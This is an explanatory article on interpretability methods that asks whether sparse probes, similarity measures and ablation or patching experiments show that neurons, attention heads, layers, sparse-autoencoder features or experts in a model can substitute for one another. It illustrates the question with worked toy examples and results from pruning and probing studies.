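# Do sparse probes and feature circuits show that two parts of a model are interchangeable?

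## What does it mean for two parts of a model to be interchangeable?

Researchers often find that two parts of a model carry the same information. For instance, two neurons may both respond when the subject of a sentence is plural, so that a person could use either one to tell singular from plural about as well as with the other. It is easy to infer that the neurons are interchangeable, meaning that either could replace the other without changing the model's behavior. People who shrink models rely on a similar inference when they delete or merge parts that look redundant, and so do people who explain models when they group parts that look alike and describe them as one.

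Few researchers argue for this step explicitly. They usually assume it when they choose a method. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) observes that people use the similarity of layers to merge them, interpret them and compare architectures, and that work in each of these areas often relies on an unstated test of equivalence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. They review the wide range of information that researchers found inside networks between 2016 and 2019, and warn that the field still has to think carefully about what the presence of this information implies.

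### The parts of a transformer, and how to intervene on them

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it by addition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give the arithmetic, which comes to this if one leaves out a rescaling step:

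x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention block consists of parallel attention heads, which bring information from other tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

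Heads and neurons all add their outputs to one stream, so an experimenter can remove, scale or replace what one of them adds without changing the others in the same block. But the later layers receive the altered sum, and a small change can grow, shrink or vanish before it reaches the output. Whether one part can replace another therefore depends on the two parts and on all the later computation.

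A component here is any part of a model that an experimenter can intervene on separately, whether a neuron, a head, a layer or a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. A feature is a learned direction in a model's activations together with its strength on each input. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) writes the approximation of an activation h as b + Dz, where b is a constant, the columns of D are the directions, and z lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. To change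 one feature, an experimenter alters z to z′ and adds D(z′ − z) to the original activation. Replacing the activation with the full reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the approximation error.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to a few neurons or features. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A feature circuit is a graph of the features that most affect a chosen behaviour, with the estimated effects between them. Building one requires interventions on the model or approximations to them.

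The two basic interventions are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input the experimenter chooses. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, an experimenter records a component's activation while the model processes "the capital of Italy is" and writes it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect components that make the answer a city, because both prompts call for a city.

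An experimenter can remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over a set of inputs, or to its value on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because it may not be a neutral state for the component. The other two options keep the model closer to its usual activations, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), but they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if a neuron adds the same vector for every input, replacing its contribution with the average would change nothing, even though setting it to zero might change the model's output substantially.

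### Four relations that are easy to confuse

If a probe predicts the plural equally well from either of the two plural-sensitive neurons, A and B, the neurons are predictively redundant, meaning they carry the same information about that property on the inputs tested. They may still encode it differently. For example, B could be low whenever A is high, and a probe would predict the plural just as well from B.

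A and B are similar if their activations rise and fall together or their weights are alike. Components with similar activity share information, but components can also share information without being similar. Similar activity also doesn't show that two components compute the same function. Garcia notes that two layers with very similar representations could compute different functions that happen to agree on typical inputs.

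Two components can also match in importance, which is how much the output changes when an experimenter ablates a component. Equally important components can have nothing else in common. For example, a car won't run without its fuel pump or without its spark plugs, but neither can replace the other.

The inference depends on whether one component can substitute for another. A component can do so if it can perform the other's function in the running model, on stated inputs and within a stated tolerance. Two components are interchangeable if each can substitute for the other.

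In trained networks, as in toy ones, one of these relations can hold without another. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, studied image classifiers, whose channels (filters applied across the whole picture) are roughly analogous to neurons in an MLP. They compared how much a channel's activity reveals about the task with whether other channels in its layer could perform its function. They deleted channels one at a time, rebuilt each one's activity from eight of its peers, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The quality of the reconstruction predicted the repair with a rank correlation of 0.423, against 0.225 for the channel's information about the task. A channel's relevance to the task was therefore the poorer guide to whether its peers could replace it, although neither correlation is large and the result concerns groups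 of peers in image networks.

### The recovered share

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, put a number on substitution by comparing two amounts of damage. Delete component i and measure how far the model's output moves from that of the intact model; call this D_drop. Then delete i again, let component j stand in for it, and measure the distance that remains, D_sub. The recovered share is

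S = 1 − D_sub / D_drop

A value of 1 means the substitute repaired all the damage, and 0 means it did no better than leaving the gap. The value is negative if the substitute makes things worse.

Chen and colleagues, who measured this share for attention heads in vision and language models, use KL divergence as the distance. It measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all possible outcomes, where P is an outcome's probability in the intact model and Q is its probability after the intervention, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

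In an invented example, deleting i moves the output by 0.40 nats and replacing i with j moves it by 0.10 nats, so S = 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. If the intact model were certain of the next word, that word's probability would fall to about 67% with a divergence of 0.40 nats and to about 90% with 0.10 nats.

The meaning of the recovered fraction depends on which activation replaces the one that was removed. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about the roles of attention heads, computes the same kind of fraction after restoring a head's own activation at some of the token positions. For one head of a Qwen model on mathematics prompts, restoring the activation over the prompt recovered 2.2% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer recovered all of it. Because the restored activation was the head's own, this result shows where the head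 contributes but doesn't show that any other head could make the same contribution.

S becomes unstable when D_drop is close to zero. Suppose deletion moves the output by 0.00002 nats. A substitute that moves it by 0.00001 nats scores 0.5, and one that moves it by 0.00005 nats scores −1.5, although all three distances are negligible. Chen and colleagues therefore compute S only where D_drop exceeds 0.00001 nats.

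The cut-off deals with the arithmetic but doesn't show why a deletion does little damage. The component may do little, or something else may already cover for it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a constructed network that contains both redundant and replaceable pairs. In a redundant pair, either member is enough, so deleting one has little effect and the function is disabled only when both are deleted. In a replaceable pair, the target is active while its duplicate, the donor, is on standby. Deleting the target does harm, and putting the donor in its place restores the function. The recovered share, S, suits replaceable pairs. For a redundant pair, D_drop is tiny and S is almost uninformative, even though each member can do without the other. A missing or erratic S is therefore not evidence against substitutability.

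### What a claim of substitutability has to state

S can differ from one input to the next, so the way of averaging matters. If the invented case had a second input, on which deletion did 0.02 nats of damage and the substitute repaired none of it, the two values of S would be 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. Averaging the damages before dividing would instead give S = 1 − 0.06/0.21, or about 0.71. Chen and colleagues compute S for each input and then average, which weights every input equally. Averaging the damages first gives more weight to inputs on which the component matters most.

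The choice of output measure can change the conclusion just as much. If the probability of the right word falls from certainty to 67%, that word is still the model's first choice, so a test that counts only correct answers would show no damage and S would be undefined. In a real example, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the output of one attention head with an average in a model of 160 million parameters. The gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers shrank from 3.790 to 1.131. By that measure the head carried most of the behaviour, but accuracy in a forced choice between the two answers was still 77.7%, well above chance.

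The invented substitute recovers a share of 0.75 but leaves 0.10 nats of damage, which is too much by Garcia's standard. Garcia, who compares whole layers, counts a pair as strongly similar when replacement moves the output by less than 0.05 nats on average, and treats 0.10 or more as a sign that the layers compute meaningfully different functions. But if deleting a component does only 0.03 nats of damage, a substitute that contributes nothing would pass Garcia's test with S = 0. Both the share and the remaining damage are needed, since either can look good while the other looks bad.

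Part j may be able to replace part i even when i cannot replace j. Garcia suggests that one reason, in the case of layers, is that an earlier layer may tolerate replacement more easily than a later one that depends on particular results from earlier layers. Chen and colleagues report each direction separately. Garcia tests for interchangeability in the strict sense by taking the worse of the two results, so a pair counts as similar only if both replacements work.

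### Three kinds of replacement

Using part j of a model in place of part i can mean three different operations, and the same pair can be interchangeable under one but not another. In the simplest case, i and j are two neurons in the same layer, with activations a_i and a_j. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, w_i or w_j, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

| Operation | What the pair adds to the stream |
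|---|---|
| None (intact model) | a_i w_i + a_j w_j |
| Write j's value into i's slot | a_j w_i + a_j w_j |
| Copy j's weights into i's slot | 2 a_j w_j |
| Delete i and let j act more strongly, by a factor α | α a_j w_j |

If the two activations are always equal, writing j's value into i's slot changes nothing, whatever the vectors w_i and w_j are. The same pair can still fail under the other two operations, because neither adds w_i to the stream.

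Even that kind of interchangeability can fail when two neurons differ in scale. If a_j is always exactly twice a_i, the neurons carry identical information, but substituting a_j's raw value for a_i's still overshoots. An experimenter can fit a conversion first, as Safaai and colleagues did when they rebuilt a channel from its peers. Where deletion had done more than trivial damage, the rebuilt activity helped in 84.3% of cases and repaired a median of 68.7% of the damage. Such a result shows that the peers hold the information in a form that a simple formula can convert, but the experimenters supplied that formula, and the unaided network does not contain it.

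Copying j's weights into i tests whether j's computation, applied to i's input, can replace i's own. Two neurons in one layer receive the same input, so the copy amounts to doubling j. Layers at different depths receive different inputs, so a copied layer has to process inputs it never received at its old position during training. Garcia's replacement test does this with whole layers, overwriting layer i with the weights of layer j and leaving the rest of the stack unchanged. Sun and colleagues copy the weights of single heads and neurons between two models of the same architecture, one of them specialised in following instructions. They prefer weights because copying an activation also carries over the signals it gathers from earlier components, which may be the only reason it looks decisive.

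Garcia also swaps the positions of two layers, which the paper calls "interchange". "Position exchange" is a safer name, because both layers still run and neither replaces the other. A good result therefore shows that their order matters little.

The last kind of replacement leaves i's slot empty. Chen and colleagues set the contribution of head i to zero and multiply that of head j, in the same layer, by a factor α between 0 and 3. They keep the α that leaves the least damage. If c_i and c_j are the vectors that the two heads normally add, this changes the residual stream by (α − 1)c_j − c_i. The change can be zero only if c_i is a multiple of c_j. When it isn't zero, the repair depends on later layers responding similarly to the original and altered streams.

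The choice of α also affects how to interpret the score S. Setting α = 1 simply deletes i, so S cannot be negative if the search includes that value. The search picks the best α for each input by comparing the result with the intact model's output, so S is an upper bound on what j could do at any strength. Removing i alone would leave j at strength 1, because heads in the same layer take the same input and the removal would not change it.

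## When does carrying the same information make one component a substitute for another?

Carrying the same information sometimes makes one component an exact substitute for another. For example, two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming weights have equal activations on every input, including untested ones. If a later unit adds the two activations with weights 3 and 2, it receives 3h + 2h = 5h, where h is the shared activation. An engineer can delete the second neuron and raise the first one's outgoing weight from 3 to 5 without changing the network's behaviour.

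Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, built a pruning method on this argument. Trained neurons rarely have exactly equal weights, so they also derived a ceiling on the damage when the weights are close. For common activation functions, the mean squared change in what the later unit receives is at most

(deleted neuron's outgoing weight)² × (distance between the two sets of incoming weights)² × (mean squared length of the input)

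In a network that recognises handwritten digits, deleting 420 selected neurons from a layer of 500 reduced accuracy only from 99.06% to 98.35%. Deleting 420 at random reduced it to 91.37%.

A more general argument doesn't assume equal weights. In *Skip-It?*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) asked when a model that processes images and text can skip layers. They prove that if the representation after a layer is close to the one before it, and the best prediction of some outcome changes smoothly with the representation, then the best predictions from the two representations are also close. They prove something similar, under other conditions, when one representation almost determines the other. In their experiments, measurements of this kind matched the places where skipping did little harm.

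These theorems compare the best predictor for one representation with the best predictor for the other. In a running model, training has already fixed the next layer's weights, so the layer applies the same weights to either representation. If b always equals −a, each determines the other and their best predictors perform identically, but a layer with weights fitted to a gets the wrong sign when b replaces a. Substituting b for a is safer when their values are close than when they only carry the same information, provided the later layers don't magnify small differences.

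### Same activity, different effects

In a network of two or three units, we can trace every value and see where the inference from shared information to interchangeability fails. Let units a and b both equal the input x, and let the output be y = 3a, so that b has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can recover x perfectly from either unit, but whether b can replace a depends on how the replacement is done.

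| Intervention, with x = 2 | Output y | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3×2 + 0×2 = 6 | – |
| Delete a | 3×0 + 0×2 = 0 | – |
| Write b's value into a's slot | 3×2 + 0×2 = 6 | 1 |
| Delete a and multiply b by 100 | 3×0 + 0×200 = 0 | 0 |
| Delete a and set b's outgoing weight to 3 | 3×2 = 6 | 1 |

Replacing a's value with b's works only because a's weight of 3 is still in place. b has no effect through its own connection, however strongly it acts. The last row shows the repair that Srinivas and Babu call "surgery". When they left it out in a small spam-detection network, their method failed completely. The repair is legitimate for someone who wants a smaller network, but it gives b a connection it did not have before.

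Pruning methods that rely on similar activity differ in whether they include such a repair. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) groups neurons by correlation, on the grounds that highly correlated neurons "encode very similar information and therefore are redundant". The method in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds pairs of neurons with similar activity, deletes one of each pair at random and then retrains the network. Choosing at random treats the two as interchangeable, but retraining can rebuild the lost connection, so good accuracy afterwards wouldn't show that the remaining neuron could replace the deleted one without retraining. The more careful method in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons only if their activations are similar and they rarely differ in whether they are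 on or off. It then calculates new coefficients so that the merged neuron represents both contributions, and adjusts the next layer to offset the remaining error.

One component can substitute for another even when their outputs look different. Suppose one component adds the vector (1, 0) to the stream and another adds (0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, compared with 1 for vectors in the same direction. But a later unit with weights (1, 1) receives 1×1 + 1×0 = 1 from the first and 1×0 + 1×1 = 1 from the second. If no other unit uses these two coordinates, either component can replace the other without changing the output. A unit with weights (1, −1) would receive 1 from the first and −1 from the second, so whether the components are interchangeable depends on the later units, which cosine similarity doesn't take into account. Among attention heads, Chen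 and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.009) between the cosine similarity of two heads' contributions and the recovered share.

"End-to-end" sparse autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output rather than to copy the activation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared them with ordinary autoencoders that did similar damage to the model's predictions, and found that the end-to-end ones reproduced the direction of the original activations much worse. The model tolerates such errors only up to a point. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) lengthened the errors of end-to-end autoencoders and found that the effect on the output stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply.

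### Units that cover for each other

Suppose a, b and c all equal 1 when some property is present, and the output is y = min(1, a + b). Then a and b are redundant with each other, and c has no effect. With all three intact, y = min(1, 2) = 1. Deleting a or b leaves min(1, 1) = 1, and deleting c also leaves 1, so single deletions don't distinguish the redundant pair from c. Deleting two at a time does, because y falls to 0 only when both a and b are deleted.

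*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of neurons in a language model whose members contribute unequally and only partly substitute for one another, so the group tolerates the loss of one member but can fail when several are removed. Some attention heads also contribute more after another head is removed, which makes single deletions even harder to interpret.

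### Agreement on familiar data

Two components can agree on every available input for different reasons. Suppose a is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural, and b is 1 when the noun nearest the verb is plural. The model uses only a to choose its output y, which is 0 for "is" and 1 for "are", so y = a.

| Start of the sentence | a | b | Intact output | Output with a deleted | Output with b in a's slot |
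|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The substitution works perfectly on short sentences. It repairs nothing with "the keys to the cabinet", and with "the key to the cabinets" it introduces an error that deletion alone would have avoided. Testing more short sentences wouldn't reveal these failures.

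Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found an early real case when they replaced part of a model with a simplified version. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where the model has to close each bracket with the right type. An attention head sets its weights on other tokens by comparing two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. Friedman and colleagues kept only the few dimensions along which these vectors varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably.

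A simplified model can also differ from the original by doing better. Forcing the head to put all its weight on the highest-scoring token produced a simplified model that stayed faithful except at nesting depths beyond those in training, where it did slightly better than the original. It still fails as a substitute at those depths, because a substitute should reproduce the original's mistakes too.

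They found a similar gap in small models trained to predict the next character of Java code. One head appeared to copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying that head cut agreement with the original on characters in repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for programming languages outside the training data. Java code with deeper nesting produced no gap, and they simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that a simplification may keep strong distinctions, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose weaker ones that matter mainly on harder inputs.

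Interpretability researchers now rely on replacements of this kind. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the circuits come from a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace the MLPs. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a small number of active features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different computation. The original network takes the absolute value of each input number separately. When Olah made a single data point account for about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that point as a whole that the original lacks. The feature disappeared in this example when Olah added a penalty for differences between how the transcoder's outputs and the original's respond to small changes in the inputs. Olah describes the work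 as very preliminary.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a related failure in a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem what evidence would be enough to show that a replacement has the original's mechanism. *Position* (2026) recommends one sensible test, which is to use inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the competing shortcuts. "The keys to the cabinet" is such an input for the plural, because its subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular.

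### How much a correlation guarantees

Two components can carry equal information about a property without agreeing closely with each other. Suppose a and b each equal the property t plus separate noise, where t and the two noises are independent and each has variance 1. Both components have a correlation of 0.71 with t, so a probe does equally well with either. But their correlation with each other is 0.5, because t accounts for half of each component's variance of 2.

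Safaai and colleagues found this gap in their image classifiers. One score for the information that two channels share about the task is the smaller of the amounts each carries alone. This score had a correlation of 0.99 with each channel's own information, but only about 0.05 with how much the channel's activity overlapped with that of its peers.

Correlation between the two components themselves is better evidence, and one can work out exactly how much it guarantees. Let a and b have mean zero, standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, and correlation r. Approximating a by kb, for some constant k, leaves a mean squared error of

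σ_a² − 2k r σ_a σ_b + k² σ_b²

The variance of a − kb is smallest when k = r σ_a / σ_b, where it equals σ_a²(1 − r²). Even the best linear rescaling of b therefore leaves a fraction 1 − r² of a's variance unexplained.

| Correlation r | Share of variance missed | Typical error, relative to a's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.95 | about 10% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

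A correlation of 0.7 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. This calculation holds only for inputs distributed like those used to measure the correlation.

Even a tiny difference between two components can matter if later layers depend on it. Let b be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let a = b + 0.1s, where s is also 1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of b. A later unit computes 10(a − b), which is s. The correlation between a and b is 0.995, and b leaves only 1% of a's variance unexplained. But if b's value replaces a's, the later unit always outputs 10(b − b) = 0 instead of s.

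In trained models, too, the size of an error poorly predicts its effect. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, altered GPT-2's activations in random directions and measured the change in the model's prediction error. The size of the alteration predicted its effect only weakly. The effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction, which the share 1 − r² does not take into account.

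Layer pruning has the same problem. According to the overview in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), people commonly choose which layers to prune by the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. If the two are nearly the same, the input looks like a good substitute for the output, and the layer looks dispensable. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026), for example, takes high similarity to suggest "functional redundancy".

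Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that a layer can be essential even if it barely changes the residual stream. For any set of distinct inputs and any size of change, however small, one can build a transformer in which the layer that changes the stream least changes it by only that amount, yet deleting that layer takes accuracy from perfect to zero. Later layers amplify the small change, while other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

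The construction is artificial, but a milder version appeared in a trained language model called OLMo (unrelated to the Olmo of the GPT-2 experiments). Its layer 16 scores as barely relevant by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The damage also depended heavily on the task. Removing block 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a coding one. Over the middle layers of three models, the cosine score correlated moderately with the change in accuracy in one model (0.46 in absolute value) and weakly in the other two (0.23 and 0.15).

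Similarity is still informative. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) found that, in all seven models it examined, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to depend less on each other's computation, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. But a layer that interacts little with others can still make a large contribution of its own, so neither high similarity nor weak interaction guarantees that a layer can be removed safely.

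### When the inference goes through

Component b can replace component a if their activations agree, up to a fixed scale, on every input that matters, their outputs have the same effect on later computation, again up to scale, and strengthening b does not disturb b's other functions.

Where the first two hold strictly, the components are interchangeable once rescaled. If a = 2b on every input and a's outgoing vector is 1.5 times b's, then a contributes three times as much as b. Deleting a and multiplying b by 4 preserves the sum of their contributions exactly, and so does deleting b and multiplying a by 4/3.

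A researcher may establish the second condition only for the behaviour under study, and then the third becomes important. Let a = b = x again, and give the network two outputs, y = a + b and z = b. If an experimenter deletes a and doubles b's activation, y is still 2x, but z changes from x to 2x. Srinivas and Babu's surgery would leave z unchanged, because it changes only the connection from b to y.

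Mixture-of-experts models show a similar conflict on a large scale. Each of their layers contains many alternative MLP blocks, or experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token and sets the weights on their outputs. These models need a lot of memory, so engineers try to merge experts. *MergeMoE* (2025) describes the traditional method as grouping experts that seem similar, averaging their parameters and adding up their routing weights, on the intuition that combining similar parameters keeps the error small. *MergeMoE* argues for combining the experts' outputs instead.

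Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, worked out what merging costs. Suppose the router gives experts i and j the weights g_i and g_j. Let m be i's share of the combined weight, and let the merged expert mix the two outputs in a fixed proportion α. In this simplified model, the squared error on an input is

(g_i + g_j)² × (m − α)² × (distance between the two experts' outputs)²

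The error is zero on every input if the experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion. Otherwise, no choice of α makes it zero on every input. For example, if the combined weight is 1, the outputs differ by 1, and m is 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, the best α is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 on every input. Two fairly similar experts may still be poor candidates for merging, because the router mixes them in different proportions on different inputs.

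Lasby and colleagues then halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, a language model that averaged 0.558 on coding tasks. Two merging methods lowered the score to 0.397 and 0.364. Their own method, REAP, scored 0.541. It deletes the experts with the smallest weighted outputs, so it doesn't require any expert to resemble another. On multiple-choice questions, however, one of the merging methods scored 0.542 and REAP 0.503, both well below the original model's 0.721. That merging method had left many experts unmerged, which makes it more like pruning than its name suggests. Lasby and colleagues think an average expert may be good enough to pick between given answers, but that writing code depends on the fine control the router loses when experts are merged.

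## What does a sparse probe measure, and does the model use what it picks?

We knew the function of every unit in the toy networks above in advance, but in a real language model, researchers first have to find the neurons that carry information about a property. A sparse probe is a common tool for this search. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the method for language models and tried it on more than 100 properties of text, including its language, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation. They used seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

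### How to build a sparse probe

To find which neurons indicate that a text is in French, a researcher first collects texts and labels each one as French or not. The researcher then runs the model on them and records the activation of every neuron in one layer. For properties of a whole text, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens.

The next step is to choose at most k neurons. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which can form about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

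- Mean difference. Compare each neuron's average activation on French texts with its average on the others, and keep the k neurons with the largest differences.
- Mutual information. Estimate how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label. This can catch a neuron that is either very high or very low on French texts, which the averages might hide.
- L1 penalty. Train a probe on all the neurons at once, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and keep the k neurons with the largest weights.
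- Adaptive thresholding. Train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat until k are left.
- Exact search. Run an algorithm that looks for the best-fitting set of k neurons and can prove that no other set fits better. This is practical only when k is small.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues ran the exact search on only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute. The other methods started from a shortlist of 1,024 neurons.

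Finally, the researcher trains a new classifier on the chosen neurons alone and tests it on texts not used in training. Gurnee and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines precision, the fraction of texts flagged as French that are French, and recall, the fraction of French texts that the classifier flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the probe flags 90 of 100 French texts and 30 non-French texts, its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and its F1 is about 0.82.

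The method used to choose neurons made little difference. Averaged over models and properties, with the best layer for each, a single neuron scored 0.832 when chosen by mean difference and 0.831 when chosen by exact search. With eight neurons, the methods scored between 0.886 and 0.906.

Eight random neurons scored 0.755. They seem to have come from the same shortlist of promising neurons, which would raise their score. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues were struck by how well random neurons predict a property. If many sets of neurons predict a property fairly well, success with one set doesn't show that the model keeps the information only there.

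### What a high score shows

A probe's score depends on the examples it has to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a probe for politicians. If the data consist only of people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for politics in general. If the data consist of politicians' names and random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people. They also found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings accounted for the rest.

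Compound words are the most instructive case for interchangeability. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to phrases such as "social security" but not to other phrases that contain only one of the two words. They found many that did this almost perfectly, but in a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property and each neuron for many properties. In one layer, they added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security". The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations they observed, which none of the three neurons could do alone.

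An invented example shows why such neurons aren't interchangeable. Suppose neurons A, B and C are each 1 on "social security" and on one other phrase, different for each neuron. Their sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on anything else. Copying B's value into A's slot leaves the sum at 3 on "social security", but raises it from 1 to 2 on B's other phrase and lowers it from 1 to 0 on A's.

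| Phrase | Intact sum, A + B + C | Sum with B in A's slot, B + B + C |
|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 |
| A's other phrase | 1 | 0 |
| B's other phrase | 1 | 2 |
| C's other phrase | 1 | 1 |

All three neurons would do equally well in a probe trained only on "social security" and its near misses. The swap is harmless on those texts, but on others it cuts the gap between "social security" and its nearest rival from 2 to 1. The combination works because the neurons differ in what else they respond to.

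The neurons a probe selects can also complement rather than duplicate one another. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of athletes in different sports. A probe for athletes in general might need several of them, since a baseball neuron is little help in recognising a basketball player. That five neurons together predict a property well is therefore no evidence that any of them could replace another.

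### Probing features instead of neurons

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders, as one of several tests of an autoencoder's quality. It selects the k features whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, and trains a probe on them. If the autoencoder has isolated the concept, a single feature should be enough. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, probes on the features of all the autoencoders clearly beat a probe on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. This baseline is easy to beat, because a model has little reason to align its concepts with single coordinates.

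A better comparison is with features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes on four text-classification tasks in eight language models. With 20 selected features, each model's average accuracy across the tasks was between 74% and 81%. With 20 random active features, it was between 46% and 48%. The tasks have two, four, two and six classes, so uniform guessing would average about 35%. The random features therefore carried some information about the classes, but far less than the selected ones. Probes on the full activations scored 79% to 86%, so the 20 selected features usually left out some information useful for the tasks.

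A selected feature may capture only part of a concept because the autoencoder has divided the concept among several features. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that activates on 95% of words starting with S, while more specific features have absorbed its function for the other 5%. A probe on the main feature would score well, but the main and specific features are not duplicates because they cover different words.

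Probing scores are at least fairly repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six *SAEBench* tests and found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. When Chanin reran it on one autoencoder with different random seeds, the five-feature accuracy was 0.800, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Even this test could not reliably rank autoencoders that differed only slightly.

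Two tests that delete features did much worse. When they deleted 500 features at a time, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained, which would mean that training made it worse. Both tests also measure how much the deletion affects a separate probe, not the model's own output, so they could show whether a few features contain all the information about a concept, but not whether the model uses that information.

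In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to test whether probes work better on autoencoder features than on ordinary activations. For each dataset, they chose whichever method did best on validation data, first from five standard kinds of classifier, then from those five plus feature probes. With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding feature probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Adding them didn't help on average when data were scarce or unbalanced either, and feature probes did no better than logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, so the result doesn't settle whether the autoencoder features are real.

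Their individual cases are better evidence about substitution. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't activate at all on the French for "living room". A component that tracked living rooms in every language would have looked the same in the English test, but the English feature could not have replaced it in French.

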